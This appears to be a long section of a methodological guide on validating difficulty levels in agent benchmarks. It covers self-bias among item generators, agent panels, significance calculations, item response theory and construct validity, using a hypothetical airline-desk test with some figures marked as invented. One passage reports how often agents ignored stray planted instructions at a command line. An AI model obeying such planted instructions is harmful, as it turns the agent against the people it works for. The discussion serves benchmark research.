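Mixing items from several generators reduces the advantage each model gets from its own items. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics test, rewording questions, sharing topics and correcting answers reduced the average self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the generators' items then reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with the combined set reduced it to 0.014. The bias was lower with more generators, at 0.031 for a simple mixture of three and 0.008 for a mixture of seven.

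Low self-bias doesn't mean the answers are right. The correction step raised the share of correct reference answers only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini. Mixing spreads the remaining errors more evenly across the competitors, but the items still need the validity checks.

A different model should check the items, because a model checking its own can let faulty ones through or reject good ones. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer from the documents they are given when they should, compared how often models accepted their own items with how often other models accepted them. On the harder tasks with several documents, Amazon's Nova Pro accepted 98.5% of its own items, while the other models accepted 55.5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 was too strict, accepting 70.4% of its own items when the others accepted 96.7%.

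Separate graders matter for the same reason. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judging models favour their own answers even when they grade against specific criteria, and that more reasoning doesn't reduce the bias. In the airline desk test, a program compares the databases, so the problem arises only if a model grades the messages to the customer. The makers should choose a grader from a different model family than any of the tested agents, if they can find one that is good enough.

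The most direct check is to compare how models rank on tasks written by different models. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models on 750 agent tasks written by several model families. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family. But GLM-5.1 passed 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest, and GPT-5.4 mini had a gap of 28.2 points. Removing each model's own-family tasks hardly changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.997), though GLM-5.1 dropped from second to third.

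Such gaps aren't necessarily bias, because one model family may write easier tasks. *PADMÉ* (2026) reports a similar problem with models used as judges. The judges' accuracy on their own agents' runs ranged from 9.1 points higher to 15.7 points lower than on other runs, and most of the difference came from how hard the runs were to judge.

The airline desk can avoid much of this confusion because each tool sequence has four stories. One model family can write two of them and another family the other two, with the program still setting the prices. Each half of the set then has the same plans and levels. With invented results for 60 items from each writer, the comparison might look like this:

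| Agent | Passed, stories by family A | Passed, stories by family B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From family A | 42 | 36 | +6 |
| From an unrelated family | 39 | 36 | +3 |

A's stories are easier for the unrelated agent too, so only three of the six extra passes suggest an advantage for A's own agent. Three items in 60 could easily be chance, and the makers would need several unrelated agents to estimate the difference in difficulty well. If the two agents swap places when the writer changes, the makers should publish both rankings instead of an average. Even if the order stays the same, the two writers could share a bias, so a small group of items written by airline staff would be a useful third comparison.

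## Testing whether higher levels are harder for agents

Items in the airline-desk set got their levels from their features, before any agent had tried them. Once the items have passed their audits, the set's makers run a range of agents, called an agent panel, on the whole set to check whether agents pass fewer items at the higher levels.

### Choosing and running the panel

A panel needs agents of varied ability, because an agent that passes nearly all or almost none of the items at both of two levels can't show which level is harder. For the airline desk, the makers might choose eight agents: two weak, four medium and two of the strongest, from at least four developers. If all the agents came from one developer, an item could look hard when only that developer's models struggle with it. The makers should report results separately for any model that wrote or checked the items.

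Apart from the model, everything should stay the same across the panel: the tools, the policy, the simulated customer, the harness and the limits on time and tool calls. The harness alone can change a score tenfold. On *Agentick*, a benchmark of puzzles on a grid, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 when it had to pick an action immediately and 0.228 when the harness asked it to reason briefly first. (Random play scores 0 and a reference program scores 1.)

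A limit on tool calls can by itself create a difference between levels. The reference solution has three calls for Mara Lindt's basic item and eight for her intermediate item. With a limit of ten, an agent could make seven extra calls on the basic item but only two on the intermediate one. The makers should set the limit well above what the longest solution needs and count how many runs reach the limit.

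Each agent should attempt each item several times, because results can vary between runs. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one agent three times on easy, medium and hard tasks in operations research. The order of the levels was clear, but the pass rate on the easy tasks had a standard deviation of 6.5 points between runs. A single run could therefore hide a small gap between levels or show one that doesn't exist. Many published results don't include repeated runs. Keren and colleagues, for example, ran most of their comparisons once and gave no error bars, because of the cost.

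Testing eight agents five times on each of 120 items takes 4,800 runs. At $0.08 per run, the cost with Gemini 3 Flash, the total is $384, though stronger models cost more. Software tasks are much more expensive. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) cites a cost of $350 to $500 for running one agent once on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

### How large the difference has to be

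Suppose an agent passes 24 of the 40 intermediate items (60%) and 18 of the 40 complex ones (45%). Two sets of 40 equally hard items would also give different scores, just by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.60 × 0.40/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40) ≈ 0.11

The 15-point difference is only 1.4 standard errors. A difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, would occur by chance about 17% of the time. By convention, a difference should be at least two standard errors, and for that the makers would need about 87 items per level:

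n = 2² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 87

If the true gap is 15 points, a trial with 87 items per level will still fail about half the time, because the observed gap will be smaller than 15 points. The makers would need about 170 items per level for an 80% chance of success.

Running the same items more often helps less than adding items. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 of the tasks every time and solved 10 every time, so the repeats gave new information about only 35. Variation between runs of the same task was about a third of the total variance. If this also held for the airline desk, five runs per item would reduce the number of items needed from 87 to about 63, and no number of runs could bring it below 57. Repeats would help more when testing less consistent agents.

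*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on the same tasks, and 36 runs each for a 1-point difference. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), this recommendation is based on ten runs of each of six agent configurations on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Two difficulty levels contain different items, so a comparison between them also depends on which items the makers happened to write, and running the agents more often doesn't reduce that source of chance variation.

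Comparing the airline desk items in pairs is a better test, because each complex item is an intermediate item with a decoy booking and a forbidden flight added. Suppose the agent gets the same result on both items in 32 of the 40 pairs, passes only the intermediate item in seven, and passes only the complex item in one. It still passes 24 intermediate items and 18 complex ones. But if the added records made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time, compared with 17% for the unpaired comparison.

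Both calculations treat the 40 items as independent, although they come from ten tool sequences with four stories each. If results on stories with the same sequence have a correlation of 0.3, the 40 items carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, since 40/(1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 21. Adding more sequences would therefore help more than adding more stories per sequence. Running eight agents on 40 items also doesn't give 320 independent results, because agents tend to fail the same items.

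A simple way to allow for all this is to calculate one number per sequence, the average drop from intermediate to complex over its four pairs and all the agents. If the drops for the ten sequences average 15 points with a standard deviation of 18, the standard error is 18/√10, or 5.7 points. The average drop is then 2.6 standard errors above zero, which is reasonable evidence that the complex items are harder for this panel.

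### Agentick's four levels

Agentick has 37 kinds of puzzle, such as mazes and chains of locked doors, with 25 versions of each at every level, so an agent makes 925 attempts per level. The table shows the success rates of four agents. PPO, named after its training method, is a set of small networks, one for each kind of puzzle at each level, that learned by trial and error. The last column is a rough calculation that treats the attempts as independent.

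| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert | Drop from hard to expert, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.494 | 0.332 | 0.223 | 0.189 | 1.8 |
| PPO | 0.606 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 0.104 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.445 | 0.259 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on correct solutions | 0.647 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.303 | 3.0 |
| Average | 0.548 | 0.334 | 0.215 | 0.173 | |

The first two steps are convincing, since every agent's success rate falls by more than four standard errors at each. The step from hard to expert is less certain. For the original Qwen3.5-4B, the drop is 0.012 and the standard error is √(0.110 × 0.890/925 + 0.098 × 0.902/925), or about 0.014. A drop this small could easily be chance, and would equal two standard errors only with about 5,200 attempts per level. *Agentick* describes every agent as getting strictly worse with difficulty, which is true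 of the figures in the table, but this agent's drop isn't evidence that the expert level is harder.

The calculation is rough because Agentick gives its six categories of puzzle equal weight, although one contains three puzzles and another nine, and because 25 versions of one puzzle are less informative than 25 different puzzles.

Success rates on five of the reasoning puzzles also could not drop further at the expert level, because GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 never solved them at the hard level. The expert versions might be much harder, but these models' results could not show it. The tests included no flagship models, which might have shown a clearer difference between the top two levels.

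### Putting agents and items on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that exam designers use for tests such as the SAT. From a record of passes and failures, it estimates agents' abilities and items' difficulties together. In the simplest version, the one-parameter model, the chance P that an agent passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the agent's ability and b the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Other values give these chances:

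| Agent's ability | Item with b = −1 | Item with b = 0 | Item with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| θ = 1 | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| θ = 2 | 95% | 88% | 50% |

Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results. The chance of success depends only on the difference between an agent's ability and an item's difficulty, so the user has to fix a zero point, for example by setting the average ability to zero.

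The model improves on raw failure rates when different agents have attempted different items. Suppose ten agents with an ability of 2 attempt one item, ten agents with an ability of 0 attempt another, and five of each group pass. Both items have a failure rate of 50%, but the model gives the first a difficulty of 2 and the second a difficulty of 0. An agent with an ability of 1 should pass the first 27% of the time and the second 73% of the time. Agents often attempt different items, for instance when makers add items later or can afford to run an expensive agent on only part of a set.

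If every agent attempts every item equally often, the one-parameter model ranks the items in the same order as their raw failure rates, so fitting it to a complete trial of the airline desk would add only a common scale. That scale still helps in comparing levels, because the same increase in difficulty lowers different agents' scores by different amounts. Moving from b = −1 to b = 0 lowers the score of the strongest agent in the table by 7 points and that of the weakest by 23. A small drop for a strong agent therefore doesn't mean that two levels are close in difficulty. The scale also shows whether items cluster at one difficulty or spread out.

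The one-parameter model gives each agent a single ability, which is a strong assumption. It implies that an agent that does better than another on easy items must also do better on hard ones. Agentick's results contradict this, since PPO beats GPT-5 mini by 11 points at the easy level but loses to it at the other three. PPO is unusual because its developers trained a separate network for each level. But agents from different developers could also differ in which kinds of difficulty they handle well, and then no single number could describe how hard an item is for all of them.

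### Faults that the model counts as difficulty

IRT estimates an item's difficulty only from passes and failures, so anything that affects whether agents pass also affects the estimate. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted the one-parameter model to results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. They warn that the estimated difficulty can depend on whether a task is feasible, how strict its grader is and how familiar agents are with it.

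Two Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, both from OpenAI's audit, are examples. The tests for one require a parameter, "edit_only", that the task does not mention. Only 9% of attempts at it succeeded, and the model's difficulty estimate for it is in the top tenth of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 reproduced the repair for the other after a hint. Agents passed that task 72% of the time, and its estimated difficulty is below the median. A single task can also have both faults. The estimated difficulty of the "edit_only" task depends partly on how many agents in the panel already know the parameter.

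Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for such faults by predicting each task's difficulty from its description and comparing the prediction with the estimate from agents' results. The estimate was 1.41 standard deviations above the prediction for the "edit_only" task and 0.56 below it for the familiar task. But the prediction was the same for both tasks and close to the benchmark's average, so in these two cases the method showed almost nothing beyond the fact that agents found one task hard and the other fairly easy. The predictor is also so weak that a gap of 0.56 is not unusual.

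More complex versions of IRT can separate some faults from difficulty. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, use a four-parameter model:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance of passing by luck, d is the highest success rate that any agent can reach, and a is how sharply the item separates weak agents from strong ones. An airline item might ambiguously ask the agent to pay with "the credit card". If even a perfect agent passes only half the time, d is 0.5. With a difficulty b of 0, a of 1 and c of 0, an agent with an ability of 3 passes 48% of the time. To fit that rate, the one-parameter model would need a difficulty of about 3, although the request is easy and the only problem is its wording.

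Estimating four numbers per item requires many agents. Duan and colleagues had 14 to 70 agents for each of four software benchmarks. Eight agents aren't enough to tell an item with a low ceiling from one that is just hard, so the airline desk's makers still need to read the failed runs.

The estimated ability has a similar problem, because it describes the model and its scaffold (or harness) together. Ge and colleagues treated it as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part, which let them predict results for new pairings of models and scaffolds that they had seen only separately. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions ranked a random success above a random failure 93% of the time, compared with 85% for predictions that used only each task's average pass rate. They caution that the split may work less well in future, as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. The split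 also can't correct for a scaffold that makes particular items harder, such as one that cuts off long search results.

### Predicting difficulty without running agents

Makers could save most of the cost of a trial if they could predict which items agents will fail. Ge and colleagues tried this for coding tasks. They had a language model grade each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easily an agent can verify the result. They then fitted a statistical model to past results to relate difficulty to these grades and a numerical summary of the task's text.

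The table shows the AUC, the chance that a random successful attempt gets a higher predicted score than a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions in the first column use only agents' average success rates, and those in the last use difficulties estimated with IRT from all the results, including the ones being predicted.

| Tasks to predict | No information about the task | Task features | Difficulties from actual results |
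|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro, with no earlier results from it | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO (making software faster), with no earlier results from it | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

The task features help in every row, and they help most when the predictor has already learned from other tasks in the same benchmark. The instruction alone often doesn't provide enough information. On SWE-bench Verified, the language model's grades gave an AUC of 0.786 when the model had only the problem statement, and 0.845 when it also had the reference solution, the tests and the state of the software. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the extra material made hardly any difference.

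An AUC can look good even if the predictor has no information about difficulty, since strong agents succeed more often than weak ones on any set of tasks. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806, although this can't rank tasks within a benchmark. So the 0.841 in the table is meaningful only in comparison with the 0.718 beside it.

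For assigning levels, the order of the tasks matters more. Krsteski and Meyer measured how well the predicted order matched the actual one using rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Their best predictor reached 0.40 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.23 on new benchmarks. The length of the task's text alone gave about 0.1. One of the more useful features was an open-weight model's uncertainty about each next word in a written line of reasoning about the task. In a further test with the same features, the predictor picked the harder of two tasks about 68% of the time within familiar benchmarks and about 60% in new ones, compared with 50% by chance.

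Krsteski and Meyer estimate that predicting the difficulty of 100 tasks this way takes a twenty-fifth as much text processing as ten agent runs on each task. But the airline desk would be a new benchmark, and 60% accuracy is too low to confirm its levels. Its makers could use the predictions to decide which drafts to try first, and could make better predictions once they have results for part of the set.

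### Asking models or people how hard an item is

A language model's grades are useful to Ge and colleagues because the model grades specific features, and a second model learns from real results how those features relate to difficulty. Asking a language model directly how difficult an item is works much worse. Most of the evidence comes from school and professional exams, where researchers can compare the ratings with real students' results.

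Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of items from four exams. The average rank correlation with the students' results was 0.28, with 0.41 in mathematics and 0.13 in medicine. GPT-4.1 did best, averaging 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models agreed with one another more than with the students, so a majority vote among models would give false confidence.

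The models were also poor at predicting their own mistakes, which matters more when testing agents. On average, there was only a 56% chance that a model had rated an item it got wrong as harder than one it got right. For GPT-5, the chance was 67%.

Newer models tend to rate everything as easy. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label reading and writing items as easy, medium or hard. The table shows how the models labelled the items that students had found hard.

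| Model | Labelled easy | Labelled medium | Labelled hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

GPT-5 put the items in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between its labels and the true levels, but it set the boundaries between levels far too high. The best result came from ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that Wang and colleagues had trained on items with known levels, though GPT-4.1 came close.

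Language models can estimate difficulty better by answering the items than by rating them. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 631 mathematics questions from a national assessment of American schools. When models estimated the share of students who would answer correctly, their estimates had correlations with the real share between −0.14 and 0.14. The team then had models play up to 300 students per question, at four levels of skill, and counted how many of these simulated students answered correctly. A combination of three models reached correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three school grades. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the three models after seeing which did best.

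Models that were weaker at mathematics were usually better at simulating students, since it was hard to get strong models to make a weak student's mistakes. Makers of agent tests have an easier task because they can run weak agents instead of prompting strong ones to imitate them.

Human judgments of difficulty aren't a reliable substitute for a trial either. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used IRT to estimate the difficulty of questions in six sets, based on the results of more than 4,000 models on each set. They compared these estimates with school grades, experts' ratings, the number of reasoning steps and similar measures. Most correlations were weak, and some were negative. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one mathematics set and −0.08 in another.

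Li and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement when they estimated difficulty from their 21 models' answers. The rank correlation between these estimates and students' results ranged from 0.13 in medicine to 0.39 in mathematics. This is partly because many items were too easy to separate stronger models from weaker ones. In medicine, 70% of the items in the hardest third for students were each solved by more than 90% of the models. A harder exam might show closer agreement.

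Difficulty for AI may track difficulty for humans more closely on agent tasks than on exam questions. For the tasks in Krsteski and Meyer's collection that had human completion times, the difficulty estimated from agents' results predicted those times with a rank correlation of 0.42, which is still too weak to use for assigning levels.

### Confirming the levels on other agents

Sorting items by how many agents passed them in a trial will create apparent levels even if all the items are equally hard. Suppose each of five agents has a 50% chance of passing each of the 120 airline items. If the makers call the 40 items with the most passes basic and the 40 with the fewest complex, the panel's success rates in that trial will be about 73% on the basic items, 50% on the middle 40 and 27% on the complex ones. A second panel of similar agents would pass about 50% at every level.

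More agents and more runs reduce this effect, but they don't remove weaknesses that the panel's agents share. If most of the panel misreads dates in one format, items with that format will end up in the top level, even though agents from another developer may solve them easily. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) was a response to this problem. It points out that difficulty defined by whether models answer correctly depends heavily on the choice of models.

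One study estimated difficulty with item response theory (IRT) from 35 models' answers to 2,000 mathematics problems, and trained a program to judge which of two problems is harder. It then used this program to guide the training of another model, which learned to rewrite competition problems into harder ones. The rewritten problems lowered the scores of more than 20 models by an average of 22%. This suggests that what was hard for the original 35 models was also hard for models more widely. However, the rewriting may also have made some problems less clear, even though GPT-5 and people checked them.

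Kordi and colleagues ran a more direct test. They divided each set of questions into ten levels by estimated difficulty, then tested Qwen3 models, which had not been used to make the estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest level to the hardest. Difficulty levels can therefore hold for new models, at least for written questions and when the estimates come from thousands of models. Estimates from a panel of eight agents give much less assurance that the levels will hold.

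The airline desk's makers are in a better position than makers who sort items by results, because they set the levels before the trial. To keep that advantage, they should leave an intermediate item at its level even if nearly every agent fails it, and inspect it for faults. Moving it to the complex level would also give that level an item with no decoy and no forbidden flight. If the trial leads them to change a template or replace items, they should freeze the new version and run it on a second panel of agents. Four might be enough, including one from a developer absent from the first panel and one released since the first trial.

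## Testing whether hard items are hard for the intended reason

If a second panel of agents also passes fewer complex items than intermediate ones, the airline desk's makers know that the complex items are harder, but not why. The extra failures could come from the decoy booking and the forbidden flight, as the level's description says, or from agents coping badly with a longer list of records.

### What construct validity requires

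Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, only 53.4% came with any evidence for it. Psychologists have several standard tests, and three of them suit difficulty levels:

| Test | What should happen | At the airline desk |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same ability | Agents that do well on the complex items also do well on another set with decoys |
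| Discriminant | Scores don't just follow something else | Success doesn't simply fall with the number of records in the database |
| Known groups | Groups that should differ do differ | Agents with the policy document avoid the forbidden flight more often than agents without it |

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends an older account by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, in which a test gains support when a network of predictions about the ability it is meant to measure comes true. One such prediction is that agents will score lower at the higher difficulty level, but many wrong explanations would also lead us to expect this.

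### 4,238 scenarios sorted by complexity

Doleh and colleagues ran all three tests on their complexity score, which combines four theories of task complexity. They used language models to write 4,238 business scenarios at three intended levels.

| Intended level | Scenarios | Average complexity score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1,465 | 16.5 | 4.2 |
| Moderate | 1,411 | 30.0 | 8.4 |
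| Complex | 1,362 | 43.5 | 13.2 |

Scores differ strongly between the levels, as the known-groups test requires. The usual measure of this difference, η² (eta squared), is the share of the variation in scores that lies between the levels rather than within them. It was 0.587, and researchers commonly call 0.14 large.

Part of this separation was built in, because the prompt specified how many analytical steps and pieces of data a scenario at each level should have, and the score rises with such counts. The software also rejected any scenario that scored two levels away from its intended level. Even so, the scenarios intended to be complex scored 43.5 on average, below the study's cutoff of 50 for "complex". If their scores follow a bell curve, only about three in ten reach that cutoff.

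The convergent test gave a mixed result. Scores from three of the four theories correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.83, but the fourth score, for how many pieces of information interact, correlates with them at only about 0.3. All four scores come from the same scenarios, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with, say, people's error rates would be.

The discriminant test went badly, with a correlation of 0.91 between complexity scores and word counts. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a scenario with more steps takes more words to describe, and the levels differ in length by design. But longer scenarios also tended to score higher within a level. The partial correlation, which removes the differences between levels, was 0.86, so about 74% of the remaining variation in complexity is associated with length (0.86² ≈ 0.74). Doleh and colleagues accept that their score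 doesn't cleanly separate complexity from length.

Five judging models from five developers agreed almost perfectly on how complex the scenarios were, with a coefficient of 0.997 out of 1. That figure covers only the 44 scenarios for which all five gave usable ratings. In a larger group of 220, agreement was lower for more complex scenarios. Even perfect agreement would only show that the judges apply the same criteria. If all five rate longer texts as more complex, they will agree whether or not the longer texts are harder. The generated files also include metadata with a field for the complexity level, and the software that prepared scenarios for scoring had access to some of that metadata.

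The 0.587 describes differences in complexity scores. No agent or person attempted the scenarios, so the study has no success rates to compare with those scores. An airline item could score high on this scale and still be easy for every agent on the panel.

### Labels that failed when models took the test

Basit, Hanif and Shafique (2026), in *MS-Exam-Gen*, had models take a test of generated multiple-choice questions about the use of MRI scans in multiple sclerosis. Their generator labelled questions easy, medium or hard, or "very hard" if they were built from several sources. In the first version, the "very hard" questions were the easiest for the models.

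The wording gave many answers away. In the hard and multi-source questions, the correct option was the longest one 68.1% of the time. A simple program that looked only at features of the options, such as their length, answered 65.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Basit and colleagues then rewrote the prompts and added filters. In new multi-source questions, for example, the correct option could be at most two words longer than the others. The program's success rate fell to 36.4%, still above the 25% expected from guessing, so some clues remain.

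| Label | Average accuracy of 12 models on the new questions |
|---|---|
| Easy | 81.3% |
| Medium | 78.8% |
| Hard | 77.7% |
| Multi-source ("very hard") | 79.3% |

Accuracy on the multi-source questions was 6.4 points lower than in the first version. The two versions share no questions, so the clues may not explain the whole change. The multi-source questions still weren't the hardest, even though they drew on about eight sources each and the hard questions drew on about two. The number of sources had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.054), possibly because the generator had to combine the sources to write the question, while a model may need only one of the facts to answer it.

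Decoys can also fail to add the intended difficulty. In *CreativityBench* (2026), agents have to find an object that can serve an unusual purpose. They scored higher when the wrong objects had similar uses to the right one than when the objects were dissimilar, the opposite of what one would expect. *No More, No Less* (2026) found the expected pattern in a different setting, where agents working at a command line come across stray instructions that they should ignore. One model ignored 88% of the instructions that had nothing to do with the task, 68% of those that matched the surrounding files and 50% of those tailored to the task. A stray instruction and a similar object are different kinds of obstacle, so neither result shows what effect Jonas Lindt's booking will have. Varying the resemblance in steps, as in the second experiment, does help, because a steady fall in success rate is harder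 to explain by an accident in one version.

### How much length alone can explain

Suppose an agent completes each step of a task correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It then completes ten steps without an error 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. In a test set with one-step items at one level and ten-step items at the next, its pass rate would drop from 95% to 60%, although the longer items require no new skill and only give the agent more chances to make an error. Another agent with a step accuracy of 99% would pass 90% of the ten-step items, so the gap between the agents would grow from 4 points on the one-step items to 30 on the ten-step items, again without any new skill being tested.

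An agent that gets each step right with probability p has a pᵗ chance of getting all t steps right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and the agent never corrects a mistake. They also tested how far length alone can lower success. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and in every turn the models had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or knowledge beyond the list. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

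The models did worse than constant accuracy would predict, because their accuracy fell as the task went on. Models that reason before answering did far better. In a version with many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. So a strong current agent should rarely fail Mara Lindt's intermediate item just because it requires eight calls, although handling a customer's request is messier than adding numbers.

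Real success rates can also fall more slowly than the formula predicts. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant risk of failure for every minute that a person would need for the task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord, who wrote the earlier paper, has since concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on, but it argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't distinguish a declining risk from differences between tasks. If half the items carry no risk and the other half a 10% risk at every step, the average accuracy on the first step is 95%, but the agent completes ten steps 67% of the time, not the 60% that a constant 5% risk would give. Running the same items repeatedly would separate the two explanations, because if the items differ in risk, the failures would keep falling on the same half.

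### AgentSynth's six levels

AgentSynth, Xie and colleagues' generator of desktop tasks, bases its levels on the number of subtasks in a chain, so the formula is a natural check. But the levels don't match the subtasks exactly. In one of their examples, a student looks up a graduation date and enters it in a calendar. The level 4 task includes scrolling back through the calendar from March 2025 to June 2024, but the level 5 and 6 tasks don't mention this step, so they don't simply add subtasks to the level 4 task.

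With o4-mini as the agent, success fell from 18% at level 1 (9 of 50 tasks) to 4% at level 6 (2 of 50). If every subtask were as hard as the first and failures were independent, the formula would give 0.18⁶, or about 3 successes in 100,000. The measured decline is much gentler. Later subtasks may be easier, because the generator suggests something simpler after the executor fails. The two successes at level 6 may also be grading errors. The grader accepts 12% of near misses, so if a third of the level 6 attempts were near misses, it would pass 4% of attempts at that level even if the agent never succeeded.

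A stronger agent allows a better comparison. GPT-5.1, in a scaffold that adds planning and self-checks, had these results:

| Level | Measured success | Predicted by 0.62ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% |
| 4 | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | 16% | 9% |
| 6 | 14% | 6% |

Up to level 3, the differences from the prediction are small enough to be due to chance, given 50 tasks per level, so compounding alone could explain the fall from 62% to 20%. From level 4 on, the agent does better than predicted, and its success rate hardly falls. The higher levels may still require new skills, because they also involve more applications and longer memory, and easier subtasks could be hiding the effect. But the decline by itself is not evidence that AgentSynth's levels test long-range planning.

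The failures that Xie and colleagues describe suggest the same thing. Agents often clicked in the wrong place, misread the screen or repeated an action that had already failed. An agent can misclick in a level 1 task too, but a level 6 task has about 45 steps where that can happen instead of 5.

If agents' success rate on a longer item is well below the product of their success rates on its parts, the item is probably hard for some reason besides the extra chances to make a mistake. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, concludes that agents often fail whole tasks even though they handle most of the parts correctly. To make this comparison, the makers need to measure success on the parts directly, as *Measuring what Matters* recommends for any side skill that could affect a score. At the airline desk, they could give agents each of Mara Lindt's three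 changes as a separate item, with the right balance already on the card.

### Removing the obstacle and adding harmless length

A more direct test is to remove the intended obstacle and see whether agents succeed more often. *ToolMATH* (2026) gives agents the same mathematics questions twice, once with only the tools they need and once with similar but unnecessary tools added. It records the number of dependent steps separately, so that failures caused by confusing tools aren't counted as failures of long planning. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) includes a condition that gives the agent clean evidence without distractors. If accuracy rises in that condition, the agent was having trouble choosing the evidence.

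Xie and colleagues' results include a rough removal test for planning. When their executor received the subtasks one at a time, the generator obtained a complete recorded solution for 65% of tasks at level 1 and 52% at level 6. When an agent received the whole request, its success rate fell from 62% to 14% between the same levels. This suggests that having to work out the sequence matters, although the compounding check allowed the opposite conclusion. But the executor used different models from the agent, and the generator could rewrite a subtask to fit what the executor had done. A clean test would give the same agent the same finished chain twice, once as a single request and once as six separate ones.

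Removing an obstacle usually makes the item shorter as well, so the makers need a control with harmless length. Sinha and colleagues built one by replacing a model's earlier answers with correct ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of a long history. When they put errors into the history instead, accuracy fell further, although the history was just as long. The extra drop came from the model seeing mistakes that looked like its own. (Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem.)

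For whole tasks, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes depth extension, which inserts necessary steps into a task, from breadth extension, which joins independent tasks into one request. It recommends depth for databases and operating systems, and breadth for websites and robots. Using both in the same environment would be more informative here, because breadth adds work without adding much dependence between steps. The airline's control version does this by charging each change to a separate card.

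The makers should measure a task's length by the number of steps in the reference solution, not the number the agent took. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A chart of success against the agent's step count would then make length appear to cause the failures, even though the failures added the extra steps.

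### Classifying failures from transcripts

Transcripts can show which obstacle an agent failed at, provided that reviewers sort the failures consistently. Wang and colleagues sort them into seven categories:

| Category | Example at the airline desk |
|---|---|
| Environment | A tool call fails and the agent doesn't notice |
| Instruction | The agent overlooks that the return flight should be the latest affordable one |
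| False assumption | The agent assumes that every Chicago trip on the account is Mara Lindt's |
| Planning error | The agent changes the return flight first |
| Accumulated errors | A wrong balance early on spoils each later choice |
| Forgetting | The agent ignores the passenger's name, though it is still in the conversation |
| Memory limit | The harness has cut the name out of the conversation |

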